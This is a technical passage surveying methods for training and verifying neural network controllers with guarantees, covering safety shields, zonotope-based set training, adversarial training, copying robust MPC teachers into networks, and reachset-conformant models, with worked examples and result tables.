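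Suppose the position at the end of the horizon is 1 + 0.5α + 0.1β, where α describes the action, β covers noise and approximation error, and both lie between −1 and 1. Positions of 1.3 and above are unsafe. A safe action must keep the position below 1.3 for every β. The worst case is β = 1, so 1 + 0.5α + 0.1 < 1.3, or α < 0.4. If the network proposes α = 0.8, the shield replaces it with a value just under 0.4.

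When obstacles are polygons, the state has to lie beyond at least one edge of each obstacle. Choosing the edge takes binary variables, so finding the nearest safe action is a mixed-integer program. To solve it faster, Kochdumper and colleagues can enclose the polynomial zonotopes in ordinary zonotopes, which makes the program linear. Any action found this way is still safe but may be further from the proposed one. They also compute reachable sets in advance, between 1 and 256 for test systems that include a small racing car and a quadrotor with ten state variables.

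The guarantee here comes from the shield, so the network itself may remain as unsafe as before. The machine has to solve an optimisation problem whenever it corrects an action, and the problem has no solution if the program cannot show that at least one permitted action is safe.

Other researchers use enclosures during training. In 2018 Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained networks with differentiable abstract interpretation, which replaces each calculation with one on simple sets that enclose the possible values. Yang, Anderson and Chaudhuri brought abstract interpretation to reinforcement learning, using a learned model of the environment. Because that model is probabilistic, so are the bounds on the worst-case reward. In *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Wendl, Koller and colleagues propagate zonotopes through the controller during training,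 then use an explicit model to prove the closed loop safe.

### One neuron

Set-based training replaces each state s in the training data with a zonotope centred at s. The zonotope has one generator of length ε for each state variable, so it is a box containing every reading that a sensor with error up to ε could give. The program propagates this zonotope through the network layer by layer. This computation is exact for linear layers. At each activation layer, the program approximates the activation function with a straight line and adds a generator to cover the line's largest error.

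For a ReLU unit whose input ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the approximating line has slope u/(u − l) and offset μ = −u·l/(2(u − l)), and its error is at most μ in either direction. If the input cannot change sign, the unit is linear over that range and adds no error.

Take a controller with a single neuron, a = max(θs − 1, 0), with θ = 2. Its sensor reads s = 1, with an error of at most 1.

1. The set of possible states is 1 + β1, with β1 between −1 and 1.
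2. The linear layer gives 1 + 2β1, which runs from −1 to 3.
3. For l = −1 and u = 3, the slope is 0.75 and μ is 0.375. The output set is therefore 1.125 + 1.5β1 + 0.375β2.

The enclosure runs from −0.75 to 3, while the true actions run from 0 to 3. Now suppose that the correct action is 1. The set-based loss adds the squared error of the centre to a penalty on the width:

½(1.125 − 1)² + 0.1·ln(3.75) = 0.140.

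Ordinary training would not change θ, because the action at s = 1 is already 1. The set-based loss has a gradient of 0.174 with respect to θ, of which 0.117 comes from the centre and 0.057 from the width. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 lowers θ to 1.83. This reduces the width of the enclosure from 3.75 to 3.38, but it also lowers the action at s = 1 from 1 to 0.83. A network with more parameters can often lose less accuracy by adjusting other parameters, for example by raising the constant term.

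### Reinforcement learning with sets of actions

Wendl and colleagues build on the deep deterministic policy gradient algorithm (DDPG), which trains two networks. The actor is the controller. The critic Q estimates the total future reward for taking a given action in a given state, with later rewards counting for less. The critic learns to match a target y, which is the reward just received plus the critic's discounted estimate for the next state. The actor learns to choose actions with high Q values.

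In the set-based version, the program pushes the box of possible states through the actor and encloses the resulting actions in a zonotope. It then pushes the states and actions together through the critic. The critic's loss is

½(c − y)² + (η/ε)·ln(d),

where c is the centre of the critic's output set, d is its width, and η sets the weight of the penalty. The gradient is itself a zonotope. Its centre, c − y, moves the whole set towards the target, and its generators pull each point towards the centre. The logarithm has a statistical origin. If every value in the set is equally likely, each has probability density 1/d, and the negative logarithm of that is ln(d).

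The simpler version uses sets only for the actor, which then maximises

Q(s, c) − (η/ε)·(ln d1 + ln d2 + …),

where c is now the centre of the action set and d1, d2 and so on are its widths in each coordinate. The fuller version also sends sets through the critic and divides the penalty between the width of the action set and the width of the critic's output.

This penalty can push a controller to ignore its input. Suppose a linear controller u = ks is trained to reproduce u = 2s over states whose mean square is 1. The accuracy loss is ½(k − 2)², and the penalty is r·ln(2εk), with r = η/ε. For r = 0.1, the total loss has a local minimum at k = 1.95, close to the correct value of 2. But the total loss falls without limit as k approaches zero, because a controller that ignores its input has an action set of width zero. For r of 1 or more, the local minimum disappears, and following the gradient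 drives k toward zero. This fits the experiments of Wendl and colleagues, in which very large penalty weights slowed or prevented convergence.

The actors had two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLU units and were trained for perturbations of up to 0.1 on four control tasks: a quadrotor moving only vertically, a quadrotor moving in a plane, an inverted pendulum, and a vehicle that must drive around an obstacle. After training, the tool CORA enclosed the reachable sets of the closed loop and computed a lower bound on the reward. The set-based agents could be verified for perturbations up to nine times as large as the other agents could.

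Verification also became faster. These are the times, in seconds, that four tools took to verify agents for the obstacle task:

| Tool | Standard training | Set-based training |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 423 | 2.0 |
| CROWN-Reach | 130 | 21 |
| JuliaReach | failed | 4.5 |
| NNV | failed | 1,903 |

CROWN-Reach does not use zonotopes, so the benefit is not limited to the type of set used in training.

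As printed, the formula for the lower bound on the reward can give a value that is too high. The reward penalises a weighted sum of absolute deviations from the goal, but the formula measures the reachable set only along the direction of the weights. If the reachable set is the points (a, −a) with a between −1 and 1, both weights are 1 and the goal is zero, the largest penalty is 2, but the formula gives 0. The error is small for the vertical quadrotor and the pendulum, where the second weight is 0.01, but it can be larger for the obstacle task, which weights both position coordinates equally.

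Training for robustness can worsen ordinary performance. With little or no perturbation, the actor-only version can do worse than standard training, and its vertical quadrotor reaches the goal later because it flies more slowly. Training took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long as standard training for the actor-only version and 4 to 5 times as long for the fuller version. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the actor-only version took nearly eight times as long. No verification tool can handle Hopper's dynamics, so the evidence for robustness there comes only from simulated attacks.

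### Penalising the sets of the closed loop

In set-based reinforcement learning, the simulator receives only the centre of the action set and returns a single next state. The program then builds a new box around that state, so the loss does not measure how an error grows or shrinks from one step to the next. In *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, Shen and Chou (2026) instead penalise the reachable sets of the whole closed loop. They presented their tool, DiffReach, at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems.

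Reducing one of the two penalties can increase the other. For the system x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with u = −Kx and a starting state within 0.1 of zero, a gain of K = 0.5 gives reachable sets of width 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025 over the first three steps, 0.175 in total. Raising K to 0.6 reduces the total to 0.125, which lowers the closed-loop penalty, but it widens the first action set from 0.1 to 0.12, which raises a penalty on the action set. The closed-loop penalty suits DiffReach, where the starting state is uncertain but the controller measures every later state correctly. The action-set penalty suits the setting of Wendl and colleagues, who assume a new sensor error at every step, because a higher gain passes more of that error on to the machine.

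#### How DiffReach computes a set

DiffReach encloses the states with Taylor models, which Schilling and colleagues also use for the plant. Its polynomials have a fixed form to suit graphics processors. They are linear in the starting state, with an optional term that multiplies this linear part by time, and an interval encloses everything the polynomials leave out. For n state variables, this representation needs on the order of n² numbers, stored in arrays whose shape never changes.

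For a continuous-time plant with a neural controller, each control period has two parts.

1. **The controller.** DiffReach requires CROWN's two linear bounds on the network's output to have the same slope, so that together they form another linear Taylor model.
2. **The plant.** The input stays constant for the rest of the period. DiffReach divides the period into small steps. At each step it inserts a trial polynomial for the trajectory into the differential equation, integrates, and repeats. It then guesses an interval for the remaining error and checks it with one more integration, much as Rungger and Zamani check their error bound, but it enlarges a guess that fails instead of splitting the set.

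Passing a linear function between the two parts preserves the input's dependence on the state. If x lies between −1 and 1 and u = −0.5x, then x + u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A tool that passes on only the interval for u, from −0.5 to 0.5, bounds x + u between −1.5 and 1.5. Shen and Chou point out that earlier combinations of Taylor models with CROWN lost the dependence in this way.

#### The loss and the training schedule

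DiffReach computes a box around the reachable set at every step, and V is the sum of the widths of all these boxes over all steps and state variables. The training loss is

prediction or tracking error + λ·log(1 + V),

averaged over the training episodes. Automatic differentiation then traces the effect of every weight on every later box and gives the gradient of V. Because of the 1 inside the logarithm, the penalty cannot fall below zero, so it does not have the unlimited descent described above for ln(d).

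The same loss works for controllers and for networks that model the plant. The controllers learn from the recorded actions of an ordinary controller, and the tracking error covers both the action and the resulting state.

An untrained network's reachable sets over a long horizon can be so large that the gradients are useless. Shen and Chou therefore start training with one-step predictions and lengthen the horizon on a logarithmic schedule. Meanwhile, they shrink the perturbation radius from a larger starting value to its target, so the largest perturbations occur only with short horizons.

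#### Measured gains

Shen and Chou tested the training on two tasks, pushing a T-shaped block and flying a quadrotor, with 1,000 random initial sets. Prediction and tracking got slightly worse, but the reachable sets became much smaller. They show these gains in plots, and their tables cover the tool's tightness and speed.

The enclosures become looser over long horizons. Shen and Chou measured this by dividing the volume of the enclosure by the volume of a set estimated from simulations. The estimated set is generally too small, so the ratio tends to overstate the looseness. For a learned model of the quadrotor in discrete time, the median ratio was 1.3 at the original horizon and 1.9 at five times that length. For the neural controller in continuous time, it rose from 1.9 to 18.6, and 42% of the runs gave infinite sets, which the median excludes. Splitting the initial set into eight pieces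 reduced the median to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

The tool is fast enough to use inside a training loop. For a neural model in discrete time, it was about 100 times faster than applying CROWN jointly across all time steps, though its sets were slightly looser. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, a calculation over 100 steps took 0.2 seconds, and the position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulations. For a planar arm with ten joints, the enclosure of the tip position was 1.8 times as wide as the simulated range in one direction and twice as wide in the other. Splitting the initial set into 512 pieces only reduced these ratios to 1.5 and 1.4.

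### Steering a planner with the sets

The same sets can guide planning while the robot moves. Shen and Chou use a form of MPC that samples many action sequences, simulates each one, and computes its reachable sets. Each sequence's score is its ordinary cost plus a penalty if the sets are too large or touch an unsafe region. Finally, the planner improves the best sequence by following the gradient of its score, this time with respect to the actions instead of the network's weights.

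Safety is a penalty in the score, not a hard constraint, so the best sequence found may still have an unsafe reachable set. When the penalty is zero, the sets meet the safety requirement, but only for the learned model of the robot. Shen and Chou suggest adding a calibrated bound on the model's error to the sets.

In simulation, Shen and Chou compared the set-based planner with a model trained on sets, an ordinary planner with the same model, and an ordinary planner with an ordinary model. With small disturbances, all three did about equally well. With large ones, the set-based planner succeeded most often, while the ordinary planner with the ordinary model did much worse, especially on the quadrotor. In one failure, that combination placed the pusher too close to the block and knocked it out of position. On a real robot arm, the set-based planner ran at about 10 plans per second, or 5 with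 the gradient step, but Shen and Chou give no success rates for the arm.

### Searching for the worst case instead

Adversarial training uses single points instead of sets. Each training step searches for the most damaging permitted perturbation and trains the network on the point it finds. The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient and moves back into the permitted range whenever a step leaves it.

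A search for the worst case gives a lower bound on it, while an enclosure gives an upper bound. In the one-neuron example, the action is 1 at the sensor reading s = 1, and the true state lies between 0 and 2. A gradient search for the largest change in the action climbs to s = 2 if it starts above 1, and finds a change of 2. If it starts below 1, it moves down until the neuron switches off at s = 0.5, where the gradient is zero, and stops with a change of only 1. The zonotope bounds the action between −0.75 and 3, so the change is at most 2, which is the true worst case. In deeper networks, the zonotope's bound is usually higher than the true worst case.

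Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, use a search during training and compute bounds only afterwards. They train a controller for a pendulum together with a storage function, a second network that acts like a measure of stored energy. The certificate covers all states whose stored energy is at most ρ, and it has two conditions:

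- The next state must also have a stored energy of at most ρ, whatever the disturbance, so the system never leaves the region.
- In each step, the stored energy may rise by no more than γ²·|d|² − |e|², where d is the disturbance and e contains the pendulum's angle and angular velocity. Added up over time, this limits the total squared deviation to γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus a term for the starting state.

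The second condition is rather weak in the first test, where γ is 100 and the disturbance is at most 0.075 newton metres. Under a constant disturbance of that size, it allows a root-mean-square deviation of up to 7.5, in combined units of radians and radians per second.

The loss penalises violations of these conditions at random points and at points found by PGD. Another term enlarges the region by pulling in states just outside it. When PGD has found no violation for several epochs in a row, the program simulates trajectories from a larger box and extends the training domain to cover those that converge. After training, α,β-CROWN checks both conditions and finds the largest ρ for which it can prove them. It divides the region into ever smaller parts until the bounds are tight enough.

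A second test removes the disturbance but lets the actuator's output deviate by up to 25% from the command. The table gives the area of the certified region, in radians times radians per second, for both tests:

| Method | Disturbed pendulum | Uncertain actuator |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic bounds on all nonlinear terms | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN before training | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| After training the storage function | 10.8 | 7.1 |
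| After training both networks | 12.5 | 8.1 |

Overall, the region in the first test became 78 times as large, mostly because of the better verifier. Replacing the quadratic bounds with α,β-CROWN, while keeping the same controller and storage function, enlarged it by a factor of 51. Training enlarged it by a further factor of 1.5. Training took 6 minutes, and the verification that followed took 26.

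Before training, PGD and α,β-CROWN both gave a region size of 8.2. After training, PGD found no violation in a region of size 13.1, and α,β-CROWN verified a region of size 12.5. The true size lies between these two values, which are close for this small system.

### Comparing the two on a robot with a camera

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of training directly in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*. Their controllers use camera images to move a simulated robot arm. They perturb the camera by up to one degree of rotation and one millimetre of displacement on each axis, which changes the image and therefore the robot's actions.

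Pushing a set through a large image network would give an enclosure too large to be useful. Huang and colleagues therefore freeze the image network and compress its output to 32 numbers. They measure how much these numbers change when the camera moves, and build a zonotope of that size around them. They pass this zonotope only through the small network that turns the 32 numbers into ten future actions. They also replace that network's smooth activation functions with ReLU units, because propagating a zonotope through a ReLU unit is exact whenever the unit's input keeps the same sign across the set.

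The loss is the imitation error plus a penalty on how far the relative width of the output exceeds a target. The weight of the penalty rises while the output is too wide and falls when it is narrow enough. The penalty is zero once the width reaches the target, so it does not push the network toward ignoring its input.

All four training methods started from the same pretrained network and used the same data, on the task of putting a bowl in a drawer and closing it. To compare them, Huang and colleagues measured how far a random camera shift moves the robot's actions. For each of 200 starting situations they drew one shift and recorded the largest change in any action over 16 states. The 199th smallest of these 200 values is a radius that a new situation will respect with a probability of at least 99%, if its camera shift comes from the same distribution. They repeated the experiment with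 three random seeds:

| Training method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.231 | 0.181 | 0.191 |
| Matching actions across camera views | 0.220 | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 0.173 | 0.138 | 0.114 |
| Set-based training | 0.111 | 0.113 | 0.077 |

Set-based training gave the smallest radius for every seed. With the first seed, the adversarially trained controller also completed less than the required 85% of its attempts, both with and without a camera shift. With the other two seeds, its radius was 1.22 and 1.48 times that of the set-based controller.

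The zonotopes were still loose. After set-based training, the zonotope was typically 16 times as wide as the largest change that the strongest attack found in the same set. For the other three methods the ratio was over 500, so their enclosures were almost useless. Even so, training on a loose upper bound reduced the measured effect of camera shifts more than training on the points found by the search did.

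A wider test compared set-based training with ordinary image augmentation on ten tasks, using only one seed. Set-based training gave a smaller radius on most tasks, but only three of its controllers met the success requirement, and only one controller trained with augmentation did. On the one task where both methods met the requirement, the set-based radius was slightly larger.

The guarantee is statistical and covers only the robot's actions, not whether the arm hits anything. It would not hold if someone deliberately moved the camera to cause trouble. The zonotope cannot replace this guarantee because it does not enclose every output the frozen image network could produce.

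Wendl and colleagues also tested adversarial training. Agents trained against a particular attack resisted that attack better than ordinary agents, but their verified rewards were no better. Junnarkar and colleagues, by contrast, enlarged their certified region with a search for violations of the same conditions that the verifier would later check. Their closed loop has only four state variables, so α,β-CROWN could divide the region finely enough to prove almost everything the search had failed to disprove. The other two studies enclose whole sets of states or features at once, and a loss computed only at points does not keep those enclosures small.

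### Training on exact sets

None of these methods trains a controller on exact reachable sets. Wendl and colleagues use enclosures because computing the exact output set of a ReLU network is NP-hard. An exact representation with hybrid zonotopes would need up to 96 binary factors for each state in their training data, for the actor's hidden layers alone. *Provably-Safe Neural Network Training Using Hybrid Zonotope Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses hybrid zonotopes to train networks so that the exact image of a set of inputs avoids an unsafe region.

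The methods above do not use extremal trajectories either. Dallas and colleagues do train on them, but they train a safety filter, which plays the same role as the shield of Kochdumper and colleagues.

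## Copying a robust controller into a neural network

Set-based training makes a network robust while it learns its task. Another approach first designs a robust controller, or computes a chain of backward reachable sets, and then trains a network to reproduce the result. The robust controller, called the teacher, is usually an MPC scheme with tightened constraints. Copying it into a network avoids solving an optimisation problem at every time step.

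### The transfer argument

A network never copies its teacher perfectly. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, deal with this by treating the copying error as a disturbance on the input. The argument has three premises:

1. The teacher tolerates input errors. Even if an error of up to ε disturbs every input, the system never leaves a certain set S, and all the states in S respect the constraints.
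2. The network is accurate throughout S. At every state in S, its output is within ε of the teacher's.
3. The system starts in S.

At the first step, the network therefore applies the teacher's input plus an error that the teacher tolerates, so the next state is also in S. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the system never leaves S and the network's behavior outside S doesn't matter.

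The argument works for any kind of approximation, including Gaussian processes. It transfers only what was proved about the teacher, so if the teacher was designed for the wrong model, the copy's guarantee also applies to that model.

The second premise is the hard one to establish, because training reduces the average error on a sample of states, while the argument depends on a bound on the error at every state in S.

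### How accurate the copy must be

Suppose x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), with w between −0.1 and 0.1, and both the state and the input must stay between −0.5 and 0.5. The teacher u = −0.7x gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k). A network that deviates from the teacher by e, where |e| ≤ ε, gives x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) + e. From x = 0.5, the next state can be as high as 0.25 + 0.1 + ε, so ε can be at most 0.15. The largest input is then 0.35 + 0.15 = 0.5, which is exactly the limit.

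A network whose error is 0.2 very close to x = 0.5 and zero elsewhere would have a tiny average error, but it could still push the state to 0.55.

The required accuracy depends on the teacher, so a designer can make the copying easier by choosing a teacher that tolerates larger deviations. With a gain of 0.6, the state limit reduces the tolerance to 0.1. With a gain of 0.8, the input limit reduces it to 0.1, because the teacher already uses 0.4 of the permitted 0.5. Clipping the network's output to the permitted range removes the input limit's effect on the tolerance, since clipping never moves the output further from a teacher's input that is within the range. With clipping, a gain of 1 tolerates a deviation of 0.3.

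### Testing the bound on random trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues check the second premise statistically. They simulate the system under the network's control from random starting states until it reaches a region around the goal where a simple control law can take over. A trajectory passes if, at every state along it, the network's control input differs from the teacher's by no more than the tolerance.

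Hoeffding's inequality then converts the share of passes into a guarantee. If all p trajectories pass, a new one from the same distribution will pass with a probability of at least

1 − √(ln(2/δ)/(2p)),

with confidence 1 − δ. Showing a probability of 99% with 99% confidence takes 26,492 trajectories. Hoeffding's inequality is wasteful here, since an exact calculation for the case without failures needs only 459.

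If the check fails, the procedure adds trajectories and tests again, and eventually retrains the network. Each new test is another chance to pass by luck, so the stated confidence is strictly valid only for a single test.

Nubert, Köhler and colleagues applied the approach to a real robot arm in *Safe and Fast Tracking on a Robot Manipulator* (2019). Their test checks the combined error of the network and the model, which is less strict than limiting each error separately. The network was about a hundred times faster than the MPC scheme it replaced. Its guarantee is again statistical.

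### Proving the bound between training points

Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the statistical test with a condition on the training data. Let x be any state and x* a training state at distance d from it. Three differences separate the network's output at x from the teacher's:

- The teacher's output changes by at most L₁·d between x and x*, where L₁ limits how steeply the teacher's output varies with the state.
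- At x*, the network is within ε₀ of the teacher. A program can check this for every training state.
- The network's output changes by at most L₂·d between x* and x, where L₂ is the corresponding limit for the network.

The total is at most ε if d ≤ (ε − ε₀)/(L₁ + L₂), so every state must be within this distance of a training state.

In the one-dimensional example, L₁ is 0.7. With L₂ = 0.8, ε₀ = 0.01 and ε = 0.15, the distance is 0.093, and six evenly spaced training states cover the whole interval from −0.5 to 0.5.

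Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method in simulation on a chemical reactor, where the controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed, and on a drone that moves only vertically:

| | Reactor | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 2 |
| Permitted inputs | 1 to 1.5 mol/L | −30 to 30 N |
| Tolerated deviation ε | 0.05 | 3 |
| Allowed error at training states, ε₀ | 0.01 | 2 |
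| Steepness limits, L₁ and L₂ | 3.15 and 3.5 | 20 and 25 |
| Required distance to a training state | 0.0060 | 0.022 |
| Training states | 6,417,883 | 1,231,052 |
| Largest deviation in closed loop | 0.00086 | 1.35 |
| Mean time per input, MPC | 20.7 ms | 41.8 ms |
| Mean time per input, network | 0.59 ms | 0.52 ms |

Neither network violated a constraint in 100 simulated runs with random disturbances.

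Most of the computation happens before deployment. The teacher must solve its optimisation problem once for every training state. At 20.7 milliseconds per state, this would take about 37 hours for the reactor on a single processor thread.

The tolerance also makes the teacher more cautious. The effect of an input error can grow with each step, so the teacher tightens its limits more for later steps in its plan. By the last tightened step of the drone's 30-step horizon, the margin is 9.4 metres at each end of a 60-metre altitude range. Alsmeier and colleagues note that adding feedback to the teacher's predictions could slow this growth.

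The reactor network's largest deviation was 58 times smaller than the tolerance. But choosing a smaller tolerance would have required more data. Even if ε₀ were as low as the error that training achieved, about 0.0014, halving ε would take about eight times as many training states.

The certificate depends on the value of L₁. For the reactor's network, the weights give a rigorous upper bound on the steepness, and the training program shrinks the weights whenever that bound exceeds 3.5. For the teacher, Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L₁ from the slopes at 10,000 sampled states, so a steeper part of the control law could have gone unnoticed. Because training reached a lower error than required, the certificate would still hold if the teacher were about 45% steeper than estimated. They also used a grid to estimate the region that the training states have to cover.

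### Using a tube to choose the training data

Earlier work used reachable sets to choose training states but did not try to prove a bound. Ordinary imitation learning needs many demonstrations because each one contains only states that the expert visits. Small errors or a gust of wind take the system to other states, where the network's errors can grow.

Tagliabue, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration-Efficient Guided Policy Search via Imitation of Robust Tube MPC*, observe that a tube-based teacher already provides the missing data. Its tube contains the states that disturbances could lead to. Its feedback law gives the right input for each of them,

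u⁺ = ū + K(x⁺ − x̄),

where x̄ and ū are the planned state and input and x⁺ is any state in the tube. Each extra example therefore takes a matrix multiplication instead of an optimisation. They enclose the cross-section of the tube in a box and sample either its corners or the centres of its faces. For their quadrotor, which has eight state variables, there are 256 corners but only 16 faces. A seven-second flight with 70 time steps yields 1,120 extra examples from the faces.

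They trained a small network to fly a figure of eight in simulation without wind, then tested it with adversarial forces of up to 30% of the quadrotor's weight. The table compares their method with DAgger, which lets the network fly and asks the expert what it would have done, and with random disturbances during training:

| Training method | Success rate after 20 to 30 demonstrations | Demonstrations until full success |
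|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | under 1% | never |
| DAgger | 98% | 7 |
| Plain imitation, random disturbances | 95% | 14 |
| DAgger, random disturbances | 100% | 10 |
| Plain imitation or DAgger, tube samples | 100% | 1 |

Sampling the faces worked better than sampling the corners. With plain imitation, the network's control inputs differed from the teacher's by 4% with faces and 26% with corners, possibly because the network was too small for the additional data from the corners. A network trained on a single simulated demonstration flew a real quadrotor along the figure of eight in the wind from three leaf blowers.

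*Output Feedback Tube MPC-Guided Data Augmentation for Robust, Efficient Sensorimotor Policy Learning* (Tagliabue and How, 2022) extended the method to networks that use camera images, with a 3D model of the surroundings to help generate the extra training data. *Efficient Deep Learning of Robust Policies from MPC* (Tagliabue and How, 2023) extended it to nonlinear teachers, whose feedback law is itself an MPC problem. The method replaces that problem with a linear approximation around its solution, so generating each extra example still takes little computation. A network trained this way learned to flip a real quadrotor from two demonstrations and less than 100 seconds of training.

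These tests are good evidence of robustness, but they do not satisfy the second premise. The disturbance set must include the network's error, and nobody has bounded that error between the samples. Covering the tube densely enough for a bound like that of Alsmeier and colleagues would take far more than 16 examples per time step.

### Learning from a chain of backward reachable sets

In *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025) train a network on sets, without giving it any control inputs to copy. They work backwards from the target along a planned trajectory, computing a zonotope for each time step. From every state in one zonotope, some permitted input brings the system into the next, whatever the disturbance. Because they use conservative linearization, the zonotopes are inner approximations of the backward reachable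 sets. The zonotopes also avoid all obstacles, so a controller that always reaches the next one solves the reach-avoid problem.

Each time step has its own small network. The data for each network are 100 states from the zonotope, 40 spread throughout it and 60 near its boundary, where it is hardest to steer the system back towards the plan. Of the 100 states, 70 are for training and 30 for validation.

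For each state, the program computes where the network's input would take the system without a disturbance. It then shrinks the next zonotope by the size of the disturbance and measures how far this point is from the centre, on a scale where 0 is the centre and 1 is the boundary of the shrunken zonotope. If the value is at most 1, the real next state will be in the full zonotope. The loss adds up these values, with an extra penalty for those above 1.

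Xu and colleagues compute the zonotopes with a slightly enlarged disturbance set to give the network room for error. For example, if the next set is the interval from −0.5 to 0.5 and the real disturbance is at most 0.1, the network's input must bring the state to between −0.4 and 0.4 before the disturbance is added. If the zonotopes were computed for disturbances of up to 0.15, every state in the current set has an input that leads to a point between −0.35 and 0.35. The network can then miss that point by 0.05 and still stay within the safe range. However, enlarging the disturbance set makes the backward reachable sets smaller.

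This margin plays the same role as ε in the transfer argument, but Xu and colleagues do not prove that the network's errors stay within it, and they say the controller has no formal guarantee. They consider existing reachability tools impractical for the long horizons of tracking problems.

Instead, they test the controller with random simulations and use conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new result against earlier ones. A car with three state variables had to pass three obstacles and reach a target. In each of three test cases, all 1,000 runs succeeded, even though the reported test disturbances were up to three times the limits in the model. Training took 7 to 9 minutes per case.

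Xu and colleagues conclude with 99.9% confidence that a new run will succeed, a figure averaged over all the sets of 1,000 runs they might have drawn. As with the 100 spacecraft runs of Lew and colleagues, success in every run tested doesn't rule out failures. After 1,000 successes, the failure rate could still be up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and the test covers only random disturbances.

The networks also worked from some states outside the first zonotope. Xu and colleagues enlarged it by 10%, 20% and 30% in every direction, and all 1,000 runs succeeded at each size. At 30%, more than half of the starts should have been outside the original set. From one such start, an earlier controller that solves an optimisation problem at each step failed because no input could bring the car into the second zonotope. The network could still steer the car to the target because it does not have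 to reach the second zonotope. Since the zonotopes are inner approximations, many of these starts may lie in the true backward reachable set.

### Where copying breaks down

If the teacher's output jumps, no continuous network can copy it closely. Suppose a car is heading straight for an obstacle, and the teacher steers with +1 if the car is slightly left of centre and with −1 if it is slightly right. The network's output has to pass through every value in between, including 0, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. Near the jump, the network must be wrong by at least 1 on one side, however much data it trains on.

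Alsmeier and colleagues exclude this case by requiring a nearby training state in the same region where the teacher's control law is smooth. Dense sampling alone does not ensure this. When the MPC problem has several local optima, they also assume that the solver chooses consistently between them as the state changes. Even under these assumptions, their closed-loop theorem holds only with probability one, for random disturbances with a continuous distribution. Such disturbances almost never drive the system exactly to an exceptional state, but a worst-case disturbance might.

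A large jump in the teacher's inputs would at least be noticeable during training. In the reactor example, neighbouring training states are at most 0.012 apart, so the network's outputs for them can differ by at most 0.042. If the teacher's inputs at two neighbouring states differed by more than 0.062, the network could not be within 0.01 of both, and training would miss its target.

The number of state variables is a second obstacle, as it is for grid-based methods. The reactor's data correspond to about 50 states along each dimension. At that density, a six-dimensional system would need about 16 billion states and over ten years of computing on one thread, at the rate achieved for the reactor.

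Ganguly, Gupta and Chatterjee (2025), in *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control*, run into the same limit for linear systems. They also add the copying error to the teacher's disturbance set. They build the copy from smooth functions centred on grid points, which guarantees any chosen accuracy but is practical only up to about five dimensions. They also prove that a large enough ReLU network can achieve this accuracy, but the proof requires at least 3^(d+4)·d units per layer for d state variables, or 98,415 units for five. The proof does not guarantee that training will find the right weights.

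The guarantee holds only inside S. A disturbance larger than the teacher was designed for can push the system out of S, and the network will still return an input there without any warning that it is outside the region where it was checked. With an MPC scheme, the optimization problem would often have no solution there, which at least serves as a warning. Alsmeier and colleagues describe a method by Hose and colleagues that checks the network's proposed inputs while the machine is running and uses a fallback from the MPC scheme when necessary, much like the shield of Kochdumper and colleagues.

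## Whether less approximation error makes a learned controller more robust

Most guarantees for learned controllers rest on a computed set that is larger than the true one. It is tempting to conclude that reducing this error would make the controllers more robust. The conclusion depends on four claims:

1. The computed set covers what the real machine does.
2. With less approximation error, engineers can certify more controllers.
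3. Training against tighter sets produces more robust controllers.
4. The improvement justifies the extra computation.

A more precise analysis of a finished controller changes only what engineers know about it. It can lead to a more robust controller only if engineers use it in training or to choose between controllers.

### Covering the real machine

A reachable set can be exact only for a model, and a small change in the model can change whether a controller meets its requirement. ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, includes a neural controller that must bring a pendulum's angle below 1 radian within half a second and keep it there for another half second. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools proved this for a network that updates the motor torque every 0.05 seconds. A fourth tool, immrax, models the network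 as responding continuously, and in that model a simulation from one corner of the starting set misses the deadline.

A model is reachset-conformant if, for every starting state, input signal and time step, its set of possible outputs (the quantities that sensors measure) contains every output the real system could produce. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for safety proofs to carry over from the model to the system. Nobody can compute the reachable set of a physical machine, so engineers check the condition against recorded runs and widen the model's disturbance set until the model can reproduce all of them.

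Suppose the model is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + w(k) with x(0) = 1, and the next three states measured in a test run are 0.62, 0.40 and 0.13. Without a disturbance, the model predicts 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so the deviations are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.005. If w lies between −a and a, the reachable sets extend a, 1.5a and 1.75a to either side of the predictions. The smallest a that covers all three measurements is 0.12. With a = 0.1, the exact reachable set after one step runs from 0.4 to 0.6, which excludes the measured 0.62.

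The result also depends on the algorithm that computes the sets. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* allows an algorithm that overestimates them. If its sets were 1.5 times too wide in this example, a = 0.08 would already cover the measurements. Switching to an exact algorithm later would shrink the first set to between 0.42 and 0.58, which excludes the recorded 0.62. Reducing the approximation error without refitting the disturbance set can therefore break a guarantee.

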